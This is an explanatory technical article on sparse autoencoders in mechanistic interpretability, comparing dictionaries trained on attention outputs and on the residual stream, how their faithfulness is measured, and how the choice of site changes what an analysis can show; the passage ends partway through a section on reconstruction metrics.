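# Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and on the residual stream: how faithful they are and how the choice changes an analysis

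## Where sparse autoencoders are trained and what faithfulness means

A language model holds its intermediate results, called activations, as long vectors of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that expresses each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, adopted SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of analysis. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the overlap between directions does little harm because only a few concepts are present at once. If this is roughly right, a sparse decomposition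 should find the directions.

Each SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations at a particular place in the network, called its site. The two sites that matter most here, the output of an attention layer and the residual stream, are only a few arithmetic steps apart.

### One token through one block

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token position through a stack of blocks. That vector is called the residual stream. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream.

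Take the last token of "The capital of France is", at position $t$, as it enters a block with residual stream $r_t$. The attention layer first normalises $r_t$ to a standard scale. The layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head $h$ multiplies the normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The same happens at every other position. The head then takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to $t$, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one:

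$$A^h_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q^h_t \cdot k^h_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\, v^h_s .$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query vector, the weights $A$ are the attention pattern, and $z^h_t$ is the head's output. If the head puts weight 0.9 on "France" and 0.1 on "capital", its output is 0.9 times the value vector from "France" plus 0.1 times the value vector from "capital". The queries and keys determine the weights but do not appear in the output.

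Joining the outputs of all heads end to end gives the vector $z_t$, the head outputs. This is the earlier of two sites for an attention dictionary, and each head still occupies its own block of coordinates there. The layer then multiplies $z_t$ by its output matrix $W_O$ to get the projected attention output $a_t = W_O z_t$, which is the later site. By now the heads have mixed: $a_t$ is a sum of one contribution per head, all in the coordinates of the residual stream. Two additions finish the block:

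$$r^{\text{mid}}_t = r_t + a_t, \qquad r^{\text{out}}_t = r^{\text{mid}}_t + m_t, \qquad m_t = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(r^{\text{mid}}_t)).$$

SAEs can also be trained on the MLP output $m_t$. Residual-stream SAEs are usually trained on $r^{\text{out}}_t$, after the whole block. Small differences between models matter when choosing the exact location for an SAE. Gemma 2, for instance, applies a second normalisation, to the output of each attention and MLP layer, before adding that output to the residual stream.

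Unrolling the additions over the first $L$ blocks shows what each kind of dictionary has to describe:

$$r^{(L)}_t = r^{(0)}_t + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^{(l)}_t + m^{(l)}_t\right).$$

A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after block $L$ must reconstruct the sum of the token's initial embedding $r^{(0)}_t$ and the $2L$ attention and MLP outputs added to it. One trained on attention outputs only has to reconstruct a single layer's output $a^{(l)}_t$, or the head outputs that produced it.

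### The autoencoder

The equations are the same at every site. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write them for an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates and a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder computes $M$ non-negative activations $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each $f_i$ by its own direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Whatever the sum misses is the error term $\varepsilon$, so that

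$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon .$$

A feature is one unit $i$ of this dictionary, with an activation on each token and a direction in activation space. A unit can meet this definition without matching a concept the model uses. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" for this reason, though much of the literature uses "feature" for both the units and the model's concepts.

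The function $\sigma$ comes in three common versions. ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on a penalty on the size of the activations (the L1 penalty) to keep most features off. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each feature, below which the activation becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged. For JumpReLU the training loss in Gemma Scope is

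$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ counts the active features and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. The average count over tokens is called L0. TopK needs no such penalty, since $K$ already fixes the count. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, train on reconstruction error alone and afterwards swap the TopK rule for a threshold, so that $K$ features are active on average and the number can vary from token to token.

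As a small example, suppose a dictionary has three features in two dimensions, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same vectors with biases $-0.2$, $-0.2$ and $-2.9$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. For the activation $x = (3, 1)$, the encoder computes $3 - 0.2 = 2.8$, $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and $2.6 - 2.9 = -0.3$. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which gives $f = (2.8,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x} = (2.8,\ 0.8)$. The error term is $(0.2,\ 0.2)$, with squared length 0.08.

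If we replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU with threshold 1, the activation 0.8 falls below the threshold, so only the first feature stays active and $\hat{x} = (2.8,\ 0)$. The squared error rises to 1.04. Whether this makes the dictionary worse depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the two-feature version has the lower loss (1.08 against 1.54), but at $\lambda = 1$ the one-feature version does (2.04 against 2.08). Lieberum and colleagues train at a range of values of $\lambda$, so their suite has several dictionaries of the same width for the same place in the network.

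### Three claims under one word

Calling a dictionary faithful can mean that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$, that the model behaves the same when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, or that the individual features are the variables the model computes with. Most people who inspect a dictionary want the third, but nearly all published scores measure the first two.

The standard measure of closeness is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one means the dictionary does no better than predicting the mean. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.23 for one Gemma Scope dictionary on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 38 of its roughly 16,000 features active on an average token. Papers don't all define explained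 variance the same way. For Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues put the squared length of $x$ in the denominator and do not subtract the mean. Suppose the mean activation has squared length 90, the variance around it is 10, and the squared error is 2. The FVU is then 0.2, so the dictionary explains 80% of the variance, but the Llama Scope formula gives 98%.

Researchers test behaviour by splicing the SAE into the forward pass, so that its reconstruction replaces the real activation and later layers run on it. The resulting rise in the model's cross-entropy loss is the delta loss. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an entry on a website for browsing SAE features, lists the losses for a residual dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The loss is 2.94 without the SAE, 3.05 with it and 12.44 when the activation is ablated. The delta loss is therefore 0.11, so the model's probability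 for the correct next token falls by about a tenth (in the geometric mean). The "loss recovered" is $1 - 0.11/9.50$, or 0.99. This is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline is the ablated model, whose loss of 12.44 is about what a uniform guess over Gemma 2's vocabulary of some 256,000 tokens would score.

Two reconstructions with the same squared error can affect the model's behaviour differently, because squared error weights every direction equally, while later layers may be insensitive to one direction and highly sensitive to another. Lieberum and colleagues found higher delta loss for residual dictionaries than for attention and MLP dictionaries, although FVU was roughly comparable across the three. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train for behaviour directly by finetuning a few of their dictionaries on a loss that combines squared error with the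 KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after splicing. A scaling factor keeps the two terms at the same magnitude, so one setting controls the relative weight on behaviour.

None of this reaches the claim about variables, and a toy case shows why. Suppose a model represents two facts about a passage: whether it is in French ($a$) and whether it is a question ($b$), each 0 or 1. It does so along perpendicular unit directions $u$ and $v$, so that $x = a\,u + b\,v$. Later layers use the $u$ part to choose French words and the $v$ part to choose a question mark. Dictionary A has two features, with directions $u$ and $v$. Dictionary B has three:

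$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad f_3 = \sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

with directions $u$, $v$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. In B, $f_1$ is active on French statements, $f_2$ on questions in other languages and $f_3$ on French questions.

Both dictionaries reconstruct all four possible inputs exactly, so FVU is zero for both. Delta loss is also zero, because the later layers receive the original vector. But only A contains the variables the model uses, and training pushes towards B. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each true half the time, the average L0 is 1 for A and 0.75 for B. An L1 penalty also favours B, with an average of about 0.85 against 1 for A. Adding the KL term does not change this, because the divergence is already zero for both.

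The difference between dictionaries A and B affects the conclusions an analyst draws. An analyst using B sees $f_1$ fire on French statements, labels it "French", and then finds it inactive on a French question. Switching $f_1$ off there changes nothing, even though the model is about to write French. To turn the French question into an English one, the analyst has to switch $f_3$ off and $f_2$ on, although language is a single variable in the model. These experiments measure causal faithfulness, which is how well a feature's interpretation predicts the change in the model's behaviour when the feature is changed. An analyst can use them to tell A from B, which isn't possible with reconstruction or splicing.

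The toy case does not show that trained SAEs are full of such composites. B uses a third dictionary entry for the combination, and in a real dictionary of fixed width that entry might reduce the loss more elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues list the matter as an open problem and cite a 2024 demonstration in toy models by Anders and colleagues. They also write that there is still no consensus on what makes a reliable quality metric for an SAE, repeating a sentence from the first Gemma Scope paper a year earlier.

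### The public dictionaries

Training a full set of SAEs takes a lot of compute and storage. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Most analyses therefore start from a published suite and are limited to the sites it covers.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Attention dictionary: before or after $W_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
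| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; three layers each of 27B and of instruction-tuned 9B, residual stream only | Attention, MLP output, residual stream | Before |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B base, all 32 layers | Attention, MLP output, residual stream | Probably after: the paper has "the output of each attention layer" |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned | Attention, MLP output, residual stream | Before |
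| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, every layer | Residual stream | No attention dictionary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, every layer; layers 0–8 of 8B, residual stream only | Attention, MLP output, residual stream | After |

What an attention feature can show depends on the last column, since a feature before $W_O$ still has separate coordinates for each head and a feature after it does not. This column is also the easiest to get wrong, because "attention output" can refer to either site. Neuronpedia labels *gemma-2-2b · 8-gemmascope-att-65k* "Attention Out", but the SAE reads the head outputs before $W_O$, as its hook name, `attn.hook_z`, shows. (The hook name identifies the point in the code where the software picks up the activation.) Neuronpedia uses the same label and the same kind of hook for an older set of attention SAEs on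 GPT-2 Small. The folders in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card are named `attn_out`, but the technical paper places this site before $W_O$ too. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Qwen3-Instruct SAE, compares the five suites in a table that uses a single letter for "attention output", although the paper's own dictionaries are trained after $W_O$ and Google's before it. The hook name or the methods section gives the actual site.

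Attention has thinner coverage than the middle column suggests. The download list on Google's *Gemma Scope* page has attention repositories for the 2B and 9B base models but none for the 27B model or the instruction-tuned 9B. Gemma Scope 2 has million-feature dictionaries only for the residual stream. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers models up to 35B parameters, including mixture-of-experts models (which route each token through a fraction of their weights), but only for the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues trained attention dictionaries for Qwen3 but did not release the weights with their paper, promising them "in the coming months".

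Gemma Scope 2 also limits work on circuits, which needs a dictionary at every layer. Google's model card recommends dictionaries with a medium L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes, but those exist at only four depths per model. The all-layer sets have target L0 values of 10 and 100, so anyone tracing a computation through the whole network must use dictionaries that are sparser or denser than recommended.

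The suites also exclude some token positions from training. Both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* filters out activations with extremely large norms, which in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B occur mostly at the first token of a sequence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the exact threshold is unspecified. Because the dictionaries were not trained on these activations, anyone who splices one into a complete forward pass has to decide how to handle them. The cautious choice is to leave the original activations in place.

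## Choosing a site: what each dictionary can show

A residual dictionary describes a running sum, while an attention dictionary describes only one layer's contribution to it, so a feature for the same thing supports different conclusions at the two sites. In "The capital of France is", the residual vector at "is" after twelve blocks may hold the word itself, the grammar of the sentence, the country and perhaps a first guess at the answer. An active residual feature for France shows that the information is present, but not which layer added it. In an attention dictionary for the twelfth layer, a France feature should be active at "is" only if that layer's heads moved information about France there. If the eighth layer moved it instead, an analyst would correctly find France in the residual dictionary and not in the attention dictionary.

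The opposite can happen too. A layer may write something small that matters to the next MLP but makes up so little of the residual vector that a sparse residual dictionary leaves it in the error term. An attention dictionary for that layer has more room for it. (A head can also attend to its own position, so not everything it writes came from elsewhere in the text.)

### Tracing a feature to heads and source tokens

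The standard method for attention dictionaries comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 Small (twelve layers of twelve heads), on the second layer of a two-layer research model called GELU-2L, and on one layer of the first-generation Gemma 2B. Each SAE reconstructs the joined head outputs $z_t$, because a feature may be spread over several heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) instead reconstructs each head's output as a separate vector, then keeps only the index of the most active feature. This gives a compact code for each head but cannot represent a feature that exists only as a combination of heads.

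Since $z_t$ has a block of coordinates for each head, so does every decoder direction $d_i$. Kissane and colleagues cut $d_i$ into these blocks, $d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}, \dots$, and take the length of each as a proxy for how strongly that head writes the feature. The score of head $k$ for feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2} .$$

Suppose a layer has three heads with two coordinates each, and a feature's direction is proportional to $(3, 4 \mid 0, 2 \mid 1, 0)$. The blocks have lengths 5, 2 and 1, so the scores are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Scaling the whole direction to unit length does not change the scores. On this measure, the feature belongs mainly to head 1.

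The score depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every token. To see what happened on a particular token, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution (DFA), which splits the feature's activation before the ReLU. With $w_i$ for the feature's row of the encoder, cut into blocks in the same way, and leaving out the bias,

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z^k_t = \sum_k \sum_{s \le t} A^k_{t,s}\; w_{i,k} \cdot v^k_s .$$

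The first sum gives each head's contribution, and the second splits that contribution by source token. Suppose three heads have encoder blocks $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(0, 0.4)$ and $(0.2, 0)$, and on some token they output $(0.1, 0)$, $(1, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their contributions are 0.06, 2.0 and 0.2, so head 2 supplies 88% of the activation, although head 1 has the highest score. Suppose also that head 2 puts weight 0.8 on "France" and 0.2 on "capital", and that its encoder block's dot product with the value vector is 2.4 at "France" and 0.4 at "capital". Then "France" accounts for 1.92 of the 2.0.

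This arithmetic is exact when the attention weights $A$ are held fixed. DFA therefore shows what information a head moved and where it came from, but takes the attention weights as given. An analyst can similarly split a residual feature over the embedding and all the layer outputs before it. But half of those outputs come from MLPs, which are non-linear, so the analyst can't split them further without an approximation. Kissane and colleagues have the same problem when they repeat DFA through earlier layers, and their tool traces only attention layers.

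### The features they found

For each dictionary, Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 randomly chosen live features (those that ever activate). They judged 80% of them interpretable on average across GPT-2 Small's layers, and 60% at layer 8, the lowest. The samples are small, so the 95% interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%, and the researchers were rating their own work.

Three families of features appeared in every model. Induction features predict that a sequence will repeat, so if "A B" appeared earlier in the text, they predict "B" after a second "A". Local context features stay active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question. High-level context features, such as one for text about pets, can stay active through most of a document. All three need information from earlier tokens, as one would expect from an attention layer.

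The most thoroughly tested example is an induction feature in GELU-2L for the token "board", which should activate on the second X in text of the form "X board … X". Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule to find such cases and tested the feature's specificity by checking whether it is active only where the rule applies. At high activations the rule nearly always applies, but at low activations there are many false positives. They attribute these to near-matches that the rule misses, to a dictionary of 16,000 features being too small for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and to interference from superposition.

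To test sensitivity, they looked for cases where the rule applies but the feature is off, and found 68 in a million tokens. They read all of them and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction each time, often because induction favoured another token more strongly. This explanation is plausible, but it changes the hypothesis after the fact. The count of 68 also doesn't give a miss rate, which would depend on how often the pattern occurs.

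Two further tests are more convincing because they could have contradicted the hypothesis. On random repeated tokens, the feature activated for "board" but not for other repetitions, so it isn't a general induction feature. In a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, the model confidently predicted "board" after "chalk" with no earlier occurrence to copy, and the feature stayed off. It activated when "chalkboard" was added earlier in the sentence.

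In the chalk test, the attention feature distinguishes predicting "board" because it appeared earlier from predicting it for some other reason. Training gives a residual dictionary after the same layer less incentive to separate these cases, since the model is about to write "board" in both. Kissane and colleagues suspect that induction features are unique to attention because they knew of none in MLP dictionaries, but they didn't search a residual dictionary for them.

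DFA and ablation both support the label of the "board" feature. DFA over 10 million tokens shows that head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero) explains 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. Most of the variance also comes from "board" as the source token, and that share rises above 99.9% when the activation exceeds 5. Ablating the feature raises the model's loss, and 82% of the total increase occurs on tokens where "board" was the correct continuation.

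Kissane and colleagues then used the head score to search for related features. They found 586 features with a score of at least 0.6 for head 1.6, about 5% of the live dictionary. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 control features with low scores for that head. Dictionary width is a concern when a family has one feature per vocabulary token, because a few such families would fill even a large dictionary.

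Some attention features are spread across several heads. For a feature active in questions that start with "Which", three heads each explain more than 10% of the variance. The heads mostly carry information from the word "Which", and that word accounts for over 95% of the variance at activations above 2. SAEs trained on each head separately would have to split this feature between them.

### How many jobs a head has

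Kissane and colleagues used the head score to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they took the ten highest-scoring features and judged by eye whether they belonged together. All ten belonged together in 14 heads (9.7%). From this they estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things.

The estimate depends on the cut-off. Eight more heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting them as single-purpose lowers the estimate to 85%. Four heads had exactly two groups, and the remaining 118 (82%) were more mixed.

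The 90% is given as "at least" because unrelated features show that a head has several jobs, while a head whose ten features are related may have other jobs that those features missed. But some heads may also have been wrongly counted as having several jobs. The annotator marked head 5.10 as polysemantic because its ten context features concerned different topics, though Kissane and colleagues concede that one could also call it a general context head. When a head's scores are low, its "top" features come mostly from other heads. The dictionaries are also imperfect, recovering between 76% and 99% of the loss depending on the layer. It seems safe to conclude that most heads in GPT-2 Small have more than one job, but the 90% shouldn't be treated as a strict lower bound, and it comes from one small model from 2019.

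The survey is more convincing as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods. The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it performs two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing URLs. Kissane and colleagues built a dataset for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time, and ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both datasets.

They also compared two induction heads in layer 5 that had looked redundant. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it performs induction after longer matches, in which at least two tokens repeat. On synthetic text, its average attention to the token that induction would pick rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match grew longer, while that of head 5.5 was already 0.7 with short matches. They then replaced one token in real text to leave only a single-token match. The attention of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that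 of head 5.5 was still 0.43. Neither experiment used an SAE, so the conclusion stands even if the dictionary is flawed.

### Before or after the output matrix

Kissane and colleagues trained only on $z$. Because the projected attention output is a linear function of it, $a = W_O z$, they expected to find the same features on either side. This is true of a perfect dictionary: if $z = \sum_i f_i d_i$, then $a = \sum_i f_i\, W_O d_i$, with the same features active to the same degree. Real dictionaries leave an error $e = z - \hat{z}$, and training decides which errors to tolerate. The two sites price them differently:

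$$\text{before } W_O:\ \lVert e \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{after } W_O:\ \lVert W_O e \rVert_2^2 = e^{\top} W_O^{\top} W_O\, e .$$

The two losses are proportional for every error only if $W_O$ stretches all directions equally. Suppose $z$ has two coordinates, and $W_O$ multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0.5. Suppose also that the dictionary can use only one feature, along either axis, to reconstruct the activation $z = (1, 2)$.

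| Feature kept | Error in $z$ | Squared error before $W_O$ | Error after $W_O$ | Squared error after $W_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | $(0, 2)$ | 4 | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Second axis | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | $(3, 0)$ | 9 |

Before $W_O$ the better feature is the second axis, and after $W_O$ it is the first. The sparsity penalty can also change. Decoder directions usually have unit length, so mapping a feature through $W_O$ rescales its activation and therefore its L1 penalty. If a model's concatenated head outputs have more dimensions than its residual stream, $W_O$ maps some directions to zero, and a dictionary on $z$ may use features to represent variation that never reaches later layers.

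The scale of $z$ is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its part of $W_O$ by 10 doesn't change the function the model computes, but it makes that head's block of $z$ ten times as large, so its squared errors count a hundred times as much. Trained models are unlikely to have scales this uneven, though nothing forces the scales to match. The head score also depends on these scales. In the three-head example, if $W_O$ stretches only head 2's block, by a factor of three, the lengths after projection are 5, 6 and 1, and head 2 (0.50) now scores higher than head 1 (0.42). An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each block by its head's part of $W_O$ before measuring its length. DFA does not need the correction, since a change in the scale of $z$ cancels against the matching change in the encoder.

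A dictionary trained after $W_O$ still allows DFA by head and by source token. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) writes the projected output as a sum with one term per head, each head's output multiplied by its own part of $W_O$. An encoder applied to this sum is still linear in the head outputs, so DFA works as before, with the encoder row passed back through $W_O$. The simple score from decoder blocks is no longer available, because all heads now write in the same coordinates. This applies to the Qwen3 attention dictionaries of He, Wang and colleagues, who train after $W_O$.

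So Kissane and colleagues' expectation is a reasonable first guess, but it does not follow from linearity. How much the features differ depends on how unevenly a layer's $W_O$ stretches the directions that $z$ occupies. One could test this directly by training both dictionaries on the same tokens, mapping the $z$ dictionary through $W_O$, and matching its features to the other's, with two training runs at a single site as the baseline. One could also train on $z$ with the loss $\lVert W_O e \rVert_2^2$, which would keep both the head blocks and the residual stream's geometry.

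### Following a residual feature through the layers

An SAE can be trained on the residual stream at any layer. Since every block adds to the stream and nothing is automatically erased, one might expect a feature that appears at layer 5 to stay active at later layers. This is hard to track with a separate dictionary for each layer, because feature 900 at one layer has no connection with feature 900 at the next. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a single SAE on the residual stream after every block, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. The same feature can then be active at one layer, at several, or at different layers for different tokens. They mainly studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and their default SAE keeps 32 features active per vector.

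Over a large sample of text, most features were active at several layers. On a single token, most were active at only one.

Lawson and colleagues measure this by treating a feature's activations as a distribution over layers and dividing the variance for one token by the variance when all tokens are pooled. If a feature is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 4 on the other half, the single-token variance is 0 and the pooled variance is 1, so the ratio is 0. If it is equally active at layers 2, 3 and 4 on every token, both variances are 2/3 and the ratio is 1. The measured ratios were roughly 1% to 10%, so real features look much more like the first case, where the active layer changes from token to token. The pooled variance was 54% to 88% of the total over all features, so most features aren't tied to one layer.

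This doesn't show that the information vanishes after one layer, because a feature can switch off while the information it represents remains in the stream. Lawson and colleagues confirm that residual vectors get longer with depth, and they standardise each vector before encoding it. A contribution that stays in the stream unchanged therefore becomes a smaller part of the input at later layers. Since only 32 features can be active for each vector, newer and larger contributions can displace it.

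Later layers could also represent the same content in a different direction. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens, a learned map from each layer's coordinates towards those of the final layer, in three of the Pythia models. Single-token activity spread out somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same. They also checked whether the SAE had learned near-identical copies of a feature for different layers and found few pairs of very similar directions. This check would miss copies that had rotated substantially.

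The multi-layer SAE performed about as well as single-layer ones on the three small Pythia models used to compare them directly. It did much worse on Gemma 2 2B, where it raised loss by an average of 1.48, compared with 0.11 for the Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 described earlier, though the training settings differ. Its features also spanned more layers in larger models, where adjacent residual vectors are more alike. The single-layer pattern may therefore be weaker in the models people now study.

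A residual dictionary describes the residual stream at a single point. A feature missing at layer 14 doesn't mean that the model has dropped what it represented at layer 12, and a feature appearing at layer 14 doesn't mean that layer 14 wrote it. Finding out when information arrived requires looking at what each layer outputs.

### One layer, three sites, and words with two meanings

Few comparisons vary only the site while keeping the model and layer fixed. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small. Their data are 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the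 other half (outer space and the space between someone's teeth, for example).

For each sentence, they record the single most active feature at the target word. A good dictionary should give the same top feature when the word has the same meaning in both sentences of a pair, and different ones when the meanings differ. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different features, and recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same feature. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of same-feature pairs whose meanings match.

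| Site | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Higher | Lower |
| MLP output | Higher | Lower |
| Attention output | Lower | Markedly higher |

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention is better at telling meanings apart, but their own control makes this hard to accept as it stands. In that control, a dictionary that picks its top feature at random scores almost 1 on specificity and close to 0 on F1. Its specificity is high because two random picks from 24,576 features almost never coincide. High specificity with low F1 can therefore also result from top features being closer to random.

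F1 has the opposite bias, since a dictionary that gave the same feature to every occurrence of a word, whatever the meaning, would still have an F1 of 0.67, from a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The open-source GPT-2 Small dictionary that Minegishi and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.73, with a recall of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.66. Half of the pairs in the data share a meaning and half don't, so these figures imply a specificity of 0.38, meaning that the top feature was the same on 62% of the different-meaning pairs. The Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B dictionaries had accuracies of 0.51 and 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

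A simpler explanation fits the differences between sites. The residual stream still contains the word's own embedding, so the most active feature there may often be one for the word "space" in any sense, which would raise recall and lower specificity. The attention output contains what the heads gathered from the rest of the sentence. Two sentences can use "space" in the same sense but share no other content, so their top attention features would differ, raising specificity and lowering recall. If so, the test measures how strongly word identity dominates at each site, and the features could still be good at all three.

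All three SAEs were trained with the same L1 coefficient, which gives different degrees of sparsity unless the activations have the same scale. The comparison supports the claim that sites differ in what their strongest feature responds to, but it doesn't support a ranking of the sites.

### Which site for which question

Two newer methods widen the choice. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) decomposes the inputs and outputs of one head at a time into features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) multiplies each residual feature's decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices, ignoring normalisation, to give the feature a query vector and a key vector in every head. An attention dictionary cannot be used this way to analyse its own layer's attention pattern, because the output it reconstructs does not contain the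 queries and keys.

| Research question | Site | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| What information is present at this token position by layer $L$? | Residual stream after block $L$ | Activity alone doesn't show which layer wrote it |
| What did this layer fetch, and from which tokens? | Attention output, before or after $W_O$, with DFA by source token | Takes the attention pattern as given |
| Which heads write a feature? | Head outputs, before $W_O$ | Measure each block after projection, and check with DFA |
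| Which parts of a layer's output are large in the residual stream's own coordinates? | Projected attention output, after $W_O$ | No simple head score from the decoder; large does not mean important to later layers |
| What are the jobs of one particular head? | Head outputs, or separate input and output features for that head | Features shared between heads are easy to miss |
| Why does a head attend where it does? | Residual stream before the layer, expanded into queries and keys | Needs an approximation for normalisation |
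| When does information arrive, and does it last? | Attention and MLP outputs of successive layers, beside residual dictionaries | A residual feature can switch off while its content remains |

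## Comparing reconstruction quality across sites

Published comparisons of attention and residual dictionaries differ on which site gives more faithful reconstructions. Much of the difference depends on how researchers calculate the score, because both the site and the dictionary affect the usual measures.

### Three runs of the model

Scoring a dictionary takes some held-out text and three runs of the model. In the first run the researcher leaves the model alone, notes its average cross-entropy loss $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}$, and saves the activation $x_t$ at the site for each token position $t$. The dictionary then reconstructs every saved activation. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation,

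$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2} .$$

The second run, with the dictionary spliced in, gives the loss $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}$, and the third, with the activation set to zero, gives $\mathrm{CE}_{0}$. The two behavioural scores follow:

$$\text{delta loss} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{0} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}} .$$

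Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction quality on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left special tokens out of the averages. They report delta loss and fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), but not loss recovered.

The second run is a much harsher test at the residual site than at the attention site. At the residual site, everything the earlier blocks wrote has to pass through the dictionary. At the attention site, the model adds the reconstruction to a residual stream that the dictionary has not touched, so a bad reconstruction can spoil only this layer's contribution.

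### What FVU and delta loss leave out

FVU adds up squared errors over all tokens, so a few very long vectors can dominate it. In an invented example, a text has 1,000 tokens. One has a squared distance of 1,000,000 from the mean, and the other 999 have a squared distance of 100 each. A dictionary that reconstructs the first token perfectly and outputs the mean for all the others has a squared error of 99,900 out of 1,099,900. Its FVU is about 0.09, which looks good, although the dictionary explains none of the variation among 99.9% of the tokens.

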